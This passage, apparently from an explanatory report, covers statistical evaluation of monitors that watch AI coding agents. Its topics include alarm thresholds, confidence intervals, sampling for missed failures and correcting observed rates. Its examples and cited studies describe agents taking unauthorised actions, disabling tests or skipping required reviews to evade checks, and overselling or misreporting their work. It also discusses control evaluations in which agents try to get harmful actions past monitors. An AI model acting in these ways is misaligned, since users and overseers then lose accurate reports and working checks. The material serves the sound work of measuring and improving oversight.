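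Recall also changes with the unit. If one alarm anywhere in a bad session counts as a catch, the monitor gets credit for flagging a harmless step before the failure or for raising an alarm after the damage is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a catch only if the first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the attacker's goal. By this standard, all the monitors tested did poorly on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, although the best had an AUROC of 0.95 on those attacks.

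### Setting a threshold from a review budget

Suppose the company's staff can review 500 alarms per 100,000 sessions, fewer than half of the current 1,240. If the company expects about 40% recall at a stricter threshold, 160 reviews will go to real failures and 340 remain for false alarms. The false positive rate can then be at most 340 / 99,600, or 0.34%. To find the threshold, the company can:

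1. Score a set of normal sessions that it did not use to train the monitor.
2. Lower the threshold from the top until just under 0.34% of those sessions raise an alarm.
3. Fix the threshold and measure recall on separate failures, repeating the calculation on new data if recall is far from 40%.

At 40% recall, precision would be 160 / 500, or 32%. If review can wait until the end of the day, the company could also collect the day's sessions and review those with the highest scores, which fixes the workload exactly.

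Pramod and colleagues also maximise recall under a limit on false alarms, which they set at 10% of harmless transcripts. They avoid F1 because it depends on how common harmful cases are in the benchmark. The 10% limit may be adequate for comparing monitors, but it would allow the company 9,960 false alarms. With that many, precision would be only 3.9% even if recall were perfect.

Sometimes no useful threshold fits the budget. If a monitor scores sessions from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of normal sessions a 10, flagging only the 10s would still exceed a false alarm budget of 0.34%. A threshold that fits the budget can also exceed it on new cases. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. A similar error would roughly double the false alarms reaching the company's staff.

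### Setting a threshold from costs

A company that can afford more reviewers can choose a threshold by comparing the costs of errors. If a caught failure costs nothing further, an alarm is worthwhile when

probability of failure > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With the company's earlier cost estimates, which put a false alarm at half an hour of work, the thresholds on the probability of failure are:

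| Failure class | Cost of a miss | Raise an alarm above | False alarms worth accepting per extra catch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised action | 10 hours | 4.8% | 20 |
| False report | 4 hours | 11.1% | 8 |
| Gaming a test | 6 hours | 7.7% | 12 |

These thresholds apply to probabilities, but a monitor's raw score usually isn't one. Without calibrated probabilities, the company can lower the threshold in small steps and count the failures and false alarms among the newly flagged sessions. It should not base this decision on the overall precision of its alarms, because a set of alarms with 19.7% precision can include many nearly certain failures among the highest scores and almost no failures near the threshold.

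By these estimates, the company should accept alarms for unauthorised actions even if 19 out of 20 are false, a far higher share than Axelsson thought people would tolerate. The calculation assumes that reviewers keep reading the alarms carefully. If they start dismissing alarms unread, the company pays for both the reviews and the missed actions, so it may do better with fewer alarms.

The test data also need a realistic share of safe actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) looks for the threshold with the lowest average cost on 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Two-thirds of these actions require approval or blocking. That threshold would probably raise too many alarms where most actions are safe. The paper also finds the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms without missing any dangerous action. This avoids estimating costs, but the result depends on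 the single lowest-scoring dangerous action.

Using different thresholds for different classes, such as a stricter one for unauthorised actions than for false reports, requires a separate score for each class. Thresholds may also need to vary by type of work, because a single overall limit on false alarms can hide a high rate on one type. In Gao's AgentDojo test, one monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging service Slack. It raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the exact Slack rate is very uncertain.

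### Running several alarms together

Suppose the company replaces its single alarm with three, one per failure class, and each wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions. The share of normal sessions with at least one alarm then has the same kind of bounds as a session with several steps:

highest single rate ≤ total false positive rate ≤ sum of the rates

| How the false alarms overlap | Total false positive rate | Normal sessions flagged |
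|---|---:|---:|
| All three alarms flag the same sessions | 1% | 996 |
| The alarms are independent | 2.97% | 2,958 |
| No session triggers more than one | 3% | 2,988 |

If the three alarms were independent, precision would be at most 400 / 3,358, or 11.9%, even if together they caught every failure. If the 1% false-alarm rate applied to each step instead of each session, a ten-step session would have 30 chances of a false alarm, and 26% of normal sessions would trigger at least one.

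To stay within the 0.34% budget, the company could allow 0.20% for unauthorised actions, 0.08% for gaming a test and 0.06% for false reports. The share of normal sessions that trigger at least one alarm then can't exceed 0.34%, however the alarms overlap. But similar failure classes often share hard negatives. An agent that deletes a folder with permission and correctly reports the deletion might trigger the alarms for both unauthorised actions and false reports. This overlap would bring the share below 0.34%, and the company could relax the thresholds after measuring it.

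For the workload, it should count each flagged session once, because a reviewer can check two alarms on the same session together.

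## How many labelled cases does an evaluation need?

The invented company's monitor caught 30 of the 90 sessions in which an agent gamed a test (class C), a recall of 33%. That figure is exact for those 90 sessions but only a rough guide to the next 90, because chance alone could easily have moved the count to 25 or 36. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true recall in about 95 of every 100 evaluations.

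### Intervals for recall

For a share p of n cases, the textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It behaves badly when n is small or p is close to 0% or 100%. For a monitor that caught five failures out of five, it would run from 100% to 100%, as if five cases had settled the matter. For small test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

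[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) works through a classifier that finds 264 of 300 cases. Its recall is 88%, with a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. The company's intervals are mostly wider:

| Failure class in the session | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
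| A, unauthorised action | 174 of 210 | 82.9% | 77% to 87% |
| B, false report | 114 of 200 | 57.0% | 50% to 64% |
| C, gaming a test | 30 of 90 | 33.3% | 24% to 44% |
| C only | 10 of 50 | 20.0% | 11% to 33% |
| All failures | 244 of 400 | 61.0% | 56% to 66% |

The ranking of the three classes looks reliable, but the company can't tell whether its monitor catches one in nine or one in three of the sessions that involve only gaming.

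Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, so the company would need some 360 sessions with gaming to estimate recall to within about five points. Class C occurs in 90 of every 100,000 sessions, so finding even 100 cases by random sampling would take about 111,000 sessions. If each took 20 minutes to read, as the quicker runs did for Barke and colleagues' annotators, that would take 37,000 hours. An evaluator therefore has to sample the logs more efficiently or produce failures on purpose.

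### Zero events and perfect scores

Suppose the company tests a new monitor on 100 normal sessions and gets no false alarms. If the true false positive rate were p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 100 sessions the limit is about 3%, which would still mean nearly 3,000 false alarms on the company's 99,600 normal sessions.

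The rule of three (3/n) puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval splits that risk between both sides, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n. Gao reports two-sided exact intervals, so zero false alarms in 75 normal cases gives an upper limit of 4.8%, compared with 4% under the rule of three. By the same method, the AgentDojo probe that caught none of 38 hijacked cases could have a true recall of up to 9%.

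A perfect score on a small class is also weak evidence. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 50 incidents with AI systems into six failure classes and tests whether a keyword classifier can assign the same classes from written descriptions. The classifier has a recall of 1.00 on "evaluation failures", where the tools meant to measure a system are themselves broken, but that class has only five incidents. The exact 95% confidence interval for five out of five starts at 0.025^(1/5), or about 48%, so the classifier might miss about half of such incidents. Raising the lower limit to 90% would take 36 successes out of 36.

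Even that interval is too optimistic, because it assumes the keyword patterns were tested on new cases. Bajaj developed them on the same 50 incidents and had no separate test set. The paper acknowledges this, presents the result as a check that the classes are consistent, and makes no claim about new incidents. A reader who saw only the table of recalls could easily miss the distinction.

The paper's main finding also has a wide interval. Of 36 incidents from public sources, 19 (53%) triggered no alert. The interval would run from 37% to 68% if these incidents were a random sample, but they aren't, because courts and regulators mostly see serious incidents.

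### Why 59 normal cases

An evaluator who wants to promise a false positive rate of at most 5% needs a minimum number of normal cases just to set a threshold. Suppose the evaluator sets it at the highest score among m normal sessions, so that none of them raises an alarm. Now take the score that exactly 5% of all normal sessions exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m sessions happened to score below that point, and the chance of this is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident, the evaluator needs

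0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

which rounds up to 59. Stricter limits need many more:

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Normal cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.34% (the company's review budget) | 880 |

This is why no threshold qualified on ST-WebAgentBench in Gao's audit. The benchmark had 23 independent normal units for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor abstained, meaning its threshold was infinite and it never raised an alarm. Gao gives it no credit for the resulting false positive rate of zero. The benchmark's test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but these came from few task templates, only 28 of them normal.

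With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be very cautious. With more, an evaluator can let a few calibration cases score above the threshold and still meet the guarantee. In Gao's audit, 100 normal cases were enough to use the second-highest score as the threshold for the 5% limit, and 372 were enough to use the twelfth-highest. The lower threshold may catch more failures, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it will catch any.

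The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, which is probably why Gao's 10% limit on false alarms failed on AgentDojo. The main probe raised 14 false alarms in 75 test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more would have been less than 0.2%. Adding more calibration cases of the same kind would not have fixed this mismatch.

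*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a simpler rule for its probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes requests. It reports recall at a 1% false positive rate only for test sets with at least 100 negatives. With fewer, a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%. One deception set has 27 honest answers, so its recall is listed as "n/a", although the best probe has an AUROC of 0.992 on it. On a larger set with 371 honest answers, no probe caught more than 7.8% of the deceptive ones at a 1% false positive rate.

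One hundred is a bare minimum. One false alarm in 100 is an observed rate of 1%, but the exact interval reaches 5.4%.

### Repeated runs of one task

All these calculations are for independent cases. Agent benchmarks often run each task several times. These runs share a goal, tools and environment, so a monitor that misses a failure in one run will often miss it in the next.

Suppose the 90 gaming sessions came from nine tasks, each run ten times, and the monitor caught every run of three tasks and no run of the other six. Recall is still 30 out of 90, but the company has learned about only nine tasks. The interval for three out of nine is 12% to 65%, compared with 24% to 44% for 90 independent sessions.

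Real runs are rarely that uniform. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if the task makes no difference. With k runs per task, the runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

number of runs / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

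*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, measured an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.48 in a pilot. With that ICC, five runs of each of 100 tasks give about as much information as 171 independent runs, and no number of repeats would raise that above 208. New tasks are therefore a better use of money than more repeats. However, the 0.48 describes agents' performance, and a monitor's alarms could be more or less correlated, so an evaluator should measure the correlation on the alarms themselves.

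To get an interval that allows for the repeats, the evaluator can resample whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test set, putting each one back, until there are as many as before. A task drawn twice counts twice, with all its runs.
2. Calculate recall on the runs of the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*ClawsBench* first averages the runs of each task, so that every task has equal weight. This changes recall if some tasks produce far more failures than others, so the evaluator should say whether the reported figure weights tasks equally. Like the textbook interval, resampling fails when the monitor caught every failure, because every resample then gives 100%. In that case, an exact interval based on the number of tasks is safer.

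Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, an interval reported as ±5 points should be ±10.

Repeated runs of a task are still useful for checking whether a monitor detects the failure or merely recognises a hard task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. A score based only on how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but exactly 0.500 within a task. Monitors that used the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

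This test needs many runs, because a task helps only if its runs include both a success and a failure. One of the datasets has 80,036 runs, but only 926 combinations of model and task have both. If an agent succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r runs is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten.

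### Two monitors on the same cases

Suppose a second monitor catches 42 of the company's 90 gaming sessions, against 30 for the first. The separate intervals are 37% to 57% and 24% to 44%. They overlap, and it would be tempting to call the result a draw. But both monitors scored the same sessions, and the sessions on which they agree reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's exact test uses only the others:

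| | Caught only by the first | Caught only by the second | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitors mostly agree | 3 | 15 | 0.008 |
| Monitors often disagree | 18 | 30 | 0.11 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were a coin toss. The gain is 12 sessions in both rows, but it is convincing only in the first. Readers can't tell which row applies from the two recalls alone, so an evaluation should publish the disagreements too.

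McNemar's test also assumes independent cases. If the sessions include repeated runs of the same task, the evaluator can resample tasks as before and calculate the difference between the monitors on each draw. Gao did this with groups of related cases. For high-stakes requests at the 10% false alarm budget, adding activations raised recall by 7.6 points, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 22.1 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain.

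Running the same system twice also helps show how much its results vary by chance. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged agent on the same retail tasks three days later. Average success didn't change, but the interval for the change was about seven points either way, and the paper treated differences of a few points on those tasks as noise. A company whose monitor is an LLM could likewise run it twice on the same sessions to see how much its results vary.

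### Many classes, many chances

An evaluator who compares two equally good monitors on one class has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference at the 5% level. With twelve independent classes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Classes that share sessions are not independent, which changes the figure, but testing more of them still makes a false difference more likely.

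Holm's method corrects for running several tests. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The p-value of 0.008 for gaming would pass as the smallest of three (the limit is 0.017) but fail as the smallest of twelve (0.004). The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

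Merging classes is often the better remedy, since it leaves fewer tests with more cases in each. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) began with 88 categories of agent error, ten of which never occurred. Two LLM judges agreed fairly well on the broad family of an error (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30), and the paper draws conclusions only at the broader levels. The company should decide which classes to merge before it looks at the recalls, or it may hide its worst class inside a better one.

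### Filling rare classes with synthetic failures

When a class is too rare to sample, an evaluator can plant failures. *Aegis* (2025) produced 9,533 runs of multi-agent systems with 14 kinds of injected error. A class with five real cases can have hundreds of synthetic ones, and the evaluator knows where each error is. *CORRECT* (2025) tries to keep such errors realistic by matching each successful run to the most similar human-labelled failure and using that failure as a template.

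*Aegis* also provides evidence that its synthetic failures resemble real ones. When the researchers converted runs into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), the synthetic runs mixed heavily with real failures from two other datasets. This suggests that the general content is realistic, but a monitor may respond to details that embeddings barely capture, such as the telltale wording in the synthetic sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used.

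*DataTrace* (2026) made a more direct comparison, using AI agents that diagnose faults in data pipelines. The three models ranked in the same order on injected and real faults, but their scores differed. GPT-5 found the right cause in 43% of the injected cases and 70% of the real ones. Nearly all the real faults were logic mistakes with no visible error, a mix quite unlike the injected one. The evidence is thin, since the 60 real runs came from only ten incidents, and three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

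Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found a worse mismatch between monitors' results on injected and natural failures. The main monitor, trained only on healthy runs, caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, depending on the dataset. On natural failures, the monitors had an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42, worse than guessing, and caught one of three fabricated results. One out of three is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 1% to 91%, so this result alone is weak evidence. Dubey had set a minimum of ten fabrications for a follow-up study but found only two in 55 runs, and so made no claim about detecting them.

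Synthetic cases are most useful for finding weaknesses. A monitor that misses an obvious, planted case of test-gaming has a problem whatever real cases look like, but a high score on planted cases may not carry over to real ones. The company should report synthetic cases in a separate row and leave them out of the 90 real cases. It should also count how many real incidents the synthetic cases are based on, because 500 variations on five incidents are closer to five independent cases than to 500.

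## How can failures be counted in a system already in use?

So far, the invented company has known which 400 of its sessions contained a failure. A real company learns this only for sessions that someone reads, and staff usually read only the ones that raise an alarm. They would find 244 failures among the 1,240 alarms and could report a precision of 19.7%. But they could not calculate recall, because the other 156 failures would be among the 98,760 sessions that nobody opened. Using only the reviewed sessions would give a recall of 244 out of 244, or 100%, no matter how many failures the monitor had missed.

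Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so the corrected recall is 67 / 117, or 57%. The same correction improves the false positive rate, from 42% to 9%.

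A related problem arises when cases with an alarm are checked differently from cases without one, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) calls differential verification. A company would have this problem if its staff read every alarm but relied on customer complaints to find misses. Customers would probably notice a deleted folder sooner than a false report they believed.

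### Reviewing sessions without an alarm

The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged sessions too. Suppose the company reviews all 1,240 alarms and 2,000 unflagged sessions, and finds 3 failures among the 2,000. Then:

estimated misses = 3 / 2,000 × 98,760 = 148

estimated recall = 244 / (244 + 148) = 62%

This estimate is close to the true 61%, but partly by luck. The exact 95% interval for three cases in 2,000 corresponds to roughly 31 to 433 misses, so recall could be between 36% and 89%. With two failures in the sample, the estimate would have been 71%, and with four, 55%. The sample also had a 4% chance of containing no failures, which would have made the estimate 100%.

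Cronin and Vickers warn about this instability. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall even after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases, and they calculated that a single one would have reduced the corrected recall to 70%.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more among unflagged sessions, because nearly all of these are harmless. If reviewers wrongly saw a failure in one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, they would add about 99 imaginary misses to the estimate, enough to lower recall from 61% to 49%. A second person should therefore check each apparent miss, and the company should decide in advance how to settle disputed labels. Reviewers might also look harder for failures in sessions they know were flagged, so it helps to mix flagged and unflagged sessions and hide the alarms.

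### Sampling by score

A simple random sample usually contains few failures, because most sessions have low scores and failures are rare among these if the monitor is reasonable. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) presents a more efficient method for problems with as few as one positive case per million. The method chooses which cases people should label using a model's estimates of how likely each case is to be positive, and adjusts the choice as labels come in.

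The company could do something simpler by dividing the unflagged sessions into two bands by score, sampling a larger share of the upper band, and scaling up each result separately. Suppose the upper band contains 130 of the 156 misses. A typical result of reviewing 2,000 sessions would then be:

| Unflagged sessions | Total | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
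| Higher scores | 4,760 | 700 | 19 | 129 |
| Lower scores | 94,000 | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 244 / 373, or 65%. Exact intervals are awkward to combine across bands, so a likelihood-ratio interval is more convenient here. It includes every total that fits the sample nearly as well as the best estimate does. The resulting interval for recall runs from 47% to 75%, which is much narrower than the 39% to 87% from the simple sample of 2,000, for the same amount of reading.

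Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band, where finding no failures in 1,300 sessions is still compatible with about 217 failures among the 94,000. Reviewers hardly ever find anything in this band, but it contains the failures that the monitor misses entirely. Without sampling there, the company would never find out if a new kind of failure started to receive the lowest scores.

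### What a second monitor adds

A second monitor can help by finding failures that the first one missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the two monitors catch failures independently, then

total failures ≈ caught by the first × caught by the second / caught by both

Suppose the second monitor catches 160 of the company's 400 failures and reviewers check all its alarms. If the two monitors' catches were independent, about 98 of the 160 would also be among the 244 failures the first monitor caught. The formula would then give 244 × 160 / 98, or about 398 failures, close to the true total of 400.

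But two monitors are likely to catch the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones. If they had 130 catches in common, the formula would give only 300 failures, and the first monitor's recall would appear to be 81% instead of 61%. The 30 failures that only the second monitor caught still prove that there were at least 274 failures, so the first monitor's recall can't be above 89%.

*From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found strongly related errors in a system that tests refrigerator compressors by their vibration. Two of its detectors each reacted to knocks and to corrupted recordings. When both raised an alarm, the reviewer confirmed a problem in 21.0% of units, hardly more than the 20.4% confirmed when only the impact detector raised one.

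The team also had the reviewer listen to 200 units that had raised no alarm. The reviewer reached a verdict on 195 and reported a problem in 26. Another detector, trained independently, flagged only 2 of these 26 at a strict threshold. The detectors may have missed the same kinds of fault, but the reviewer may also have been wrong. In a blind test on difficult recordings, excluding undecided cases, the reviewer recognised 19 of 21 units with deliberately planted faults but also reported a problem in 11 of 19 normal units. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the 26 apparent misses were probably not faults.

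### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor is built with GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the conversation, tool calls and the agent's reasoning, gives suspicious sessions a category and severity, and passes them to people.

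In five months, the monitoring system covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, fell outside its coverage. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because employees were deliberately testing the system.

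OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and that it found further incidents. The employees' reports serve as a second monitor. If OpenAI's monitor had missed many of them, its recall would have been poor, so the result is mildly reassuring. But Tarre's article doesn't give the number of reports. If there were ten, the monitor's true recall for such cases could still be as low as 69%.

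Even hundreds of reports would measure recall only for failures that employees notice. If an agent hid its actions well, both the employees and the monitor might miss them, and neither count would include the failure. The further incidents show that the monitor catches some things that employees don't report, but they don't show how many failures both miss. For the same reason, the lack of alerts at the highest level could mean either that no such behaviour occurred or that the monitor missed it.

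OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. If one unflagged trajectory in 100,000 contained a serious failure, reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 300,000 to find three. OpenAI says it needs more red-teaming and more control evaluations, in which an agent deliberately tries to get harmful actions past the monitor. Recall is easy to calculate in these tests because the testers know how many attempts they made. The monitor scored perfectly on one test of sabotaged code, although OpenAI notes that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

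### Coding agents in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce tried to measure how often coding agents misbehave with ordinary users. It looked for two kinds of failure in about 8,600 sessions from its own staff and from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to contribute. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, for instance by disabling a test or skipping a required review. In overselling, it leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.

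| Source and behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-chat, monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat, overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce staff, monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce staff, overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions with a detailed rubric for each behaviour. To develop the rubrics, the team ran them on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases the judge rated severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then generated the strongest argument it could against each severe verdict and either upheld or overturned it. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics.

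These checks focus on severe verdicts, so they mainly protect against false alarms about severe cases. They provide much less evidence about severe cases the judge missed, and the study doesn't report the judge's recall or false positive rate. Transluce says that lying by omission was difficult to detect and that it called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, so the severe rates may be too low. The much higher rates for cases of any severity are less certain in both directions, because the second model didn't check the milder verdicts.

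The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions the sample includes. One user accounted for 41 severe cases of evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules for code review. If those 41 sessions had been clean, the rate of severe evasion would have been about 1.1%. Many other sessions had no review or test to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 14.7%. Adding the 1.9% and 1.8% doesn't give the share of sessions with a severe failure, because a session in which an agent skips a review and then claims that it passed belongs to both classes.

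Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, but counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to it or corrected it. GPT-5.4 first extracted 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it rejected almost half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. The most common failures were:

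- violating an explicit instruction or constraint (38.3% of episodes)
- misreading what the developer wanted (27.0%)
- misreporting the agent's own work (22.6%)
- writing faulty code (17.8%)

With the smaller classes, the shares add up to about 130% because an episode can have several labels.

Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. To check for missed episodes, two annotators rated the coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. This is better than no check, but it doesn't measure recall, because a session with one missed episode could receive the same rating whether the model had found two others or twenty.

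Tang and colleagues deliberately leave out failures that developers noticed but corrected without comment. Their data also can't include failures that developers never noticed. False reports are probably undercounted the most, because a developer who believes that the tests passed has no reason to object. They find that misreporting has grown as a share of all episodes over time. Agents may be misreporting more relative to other failures, or developers may have become better at catching it, and it's impossible to tell which from records of complaints.

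### Correcting an observed rate

If an evaluator knows a monitor's recall and false positive rate, the share of sessions that raise an alarm is enough to estimate the share that contain a failure. With π for prevalence, as in the formula for precision:

alarm rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Solving for π gives

π = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

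*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For the company, π = (1.24% − 1%) / (61% − 1%) = 0.4%, or 400 failures, which is correct. The company could use the formula to track the failure rate from month to month, as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

When failures are rare, however, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the company put that rate at 1.1% instead of 1%, it would estimate 234 failures. At 0.9%, it would estimate 566. Measuring the rate on 2,000 normal sessions would leave an uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points either way, which is far too imprecise for estimating rare failures.

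Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a correct negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false positive rate was measured on only 32 people.

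The formula can also give a negative prevalence if the monitor does better than chance and the alarm rate is below its assumed false positive rate. A negative result is a warning that the assumed rates don't fit the data. If recall equals the false positive rate, the denominator is zero and the alarms contain no information about prevalence.

The same correction works for the mistakes of an LLM judge or a human reviewer. Suppose Transluce's judge recognised 70% of severe evasion cases. With no false alarms, the observed 1.9% would imply a true rate of 2.7%. If the judge also flagged 1% of sessions without severe evasion, the true rate would be 1.3%. Both of the judge's error rates here are invented, but the example shows why it would be valuable to measure the real ones.

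Feng and colleagues used the formula to correct their reviewer's labels, which reduced the estimated share of unflagged compressors with a problem from 13.3% to between 4% and 10%. They took the recall of 90.5% from the blind test. They assumed a false positive rate of 5% to 10%, because the test had covered only difficult recordings and its rate of 58% was clearly too high for ordinary units. The corrected range therefore depends on a false positive rate that the team supported with indirect evidence but did not measure directly.

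### Correcting the shares of several classes

A monitor that names failures also distorts the mix of classes, and its confusion matrix can be used to undo the distortion. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed the method for classifiers that meet a new mix of cases, such as a pneumonia detector at the start of an epidemic. For each name the monitor can give:

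observed share of the name = sum over all classes of (chance that the class gets this name × true share of the class)

This gives one equation for each name. If C is the matrix of these chances, s the list of observed shares and t the list of true shares, then s = C × t, so

t = C⁻¹ × s

The evaluator measures C on labelled cases and s on unlabelled cases from the system in use. With only two classes, failure and normal, the method reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula.

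The correction works poorly when a monitor barely tells two classes apart. Suppose it gives the right name to 55% of the cases in each of two classes, A and B, and the wrong one to 45%. If a is the true share of A, then

observed share of A = 0.55a + 0.45(1 − a) = 0.45 + 0.10a

a = (observed share − 0.45) / 0.10

When the observed share of A rises from 50% to 51%, the corrected share rises from 50% to 60%, so a one-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. With 1,240 cases, chance alone could move the observed share by almost three points either way, and the corrected share by about 28. If the monitor named 95% of each class correctly, a one-point error would grow to only 1.1 points.

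Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. Every class that occurs in use must also occur in the labelled data. The matrix must be invertible, which rules out a monitor that can't distinguish two classes at all. The mix of classes may change, but the cases within each class must look the same as before. A company can check invertibility with its labelled data, and it can merge two classes if the monitor confuses them too often. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant that uses the probabilities a classifier assigns to each class instead of its best guess. The resulting matrix must also be invertible.

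The last assumption is especially doubtful when failure classes overlap. If the invented company's agents stopped taking unauthorised actions, for example, its recall for false reports would fall from 57% to 60 / 140, or 43%. Dividing the 60 caught sessions by the old 57% would then give an estimate of 105 sessions instead of 140. Lipton and colleagues' method also requires each case to belong to exactly one class. The company could meet both requirements by treating each combination of classes as a separate class, but it would need enough labelled sessions of every combination and a monitor that can tell the combinations apart.

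## Do the results hold when tasks, tools or failures change?

The method of Lipton and colleagues assumes that only the mix of classes changes between the labelled data and real use. Often more changes than that. A company may connect its agents to new tools or give them new kinds of work, and the agents may start to fail in ways that nobody has labelled. A difference between the cases a monitor was built or tested on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift. Four kinds matter most here:

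| What changes | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Same | Same | Falls as failures become rarer |
| Mix of failure classes | Same for each combination of classes, but overall recall moves | Same | Moves with overall recall |
| Inputs, such as tools, tasks or users | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
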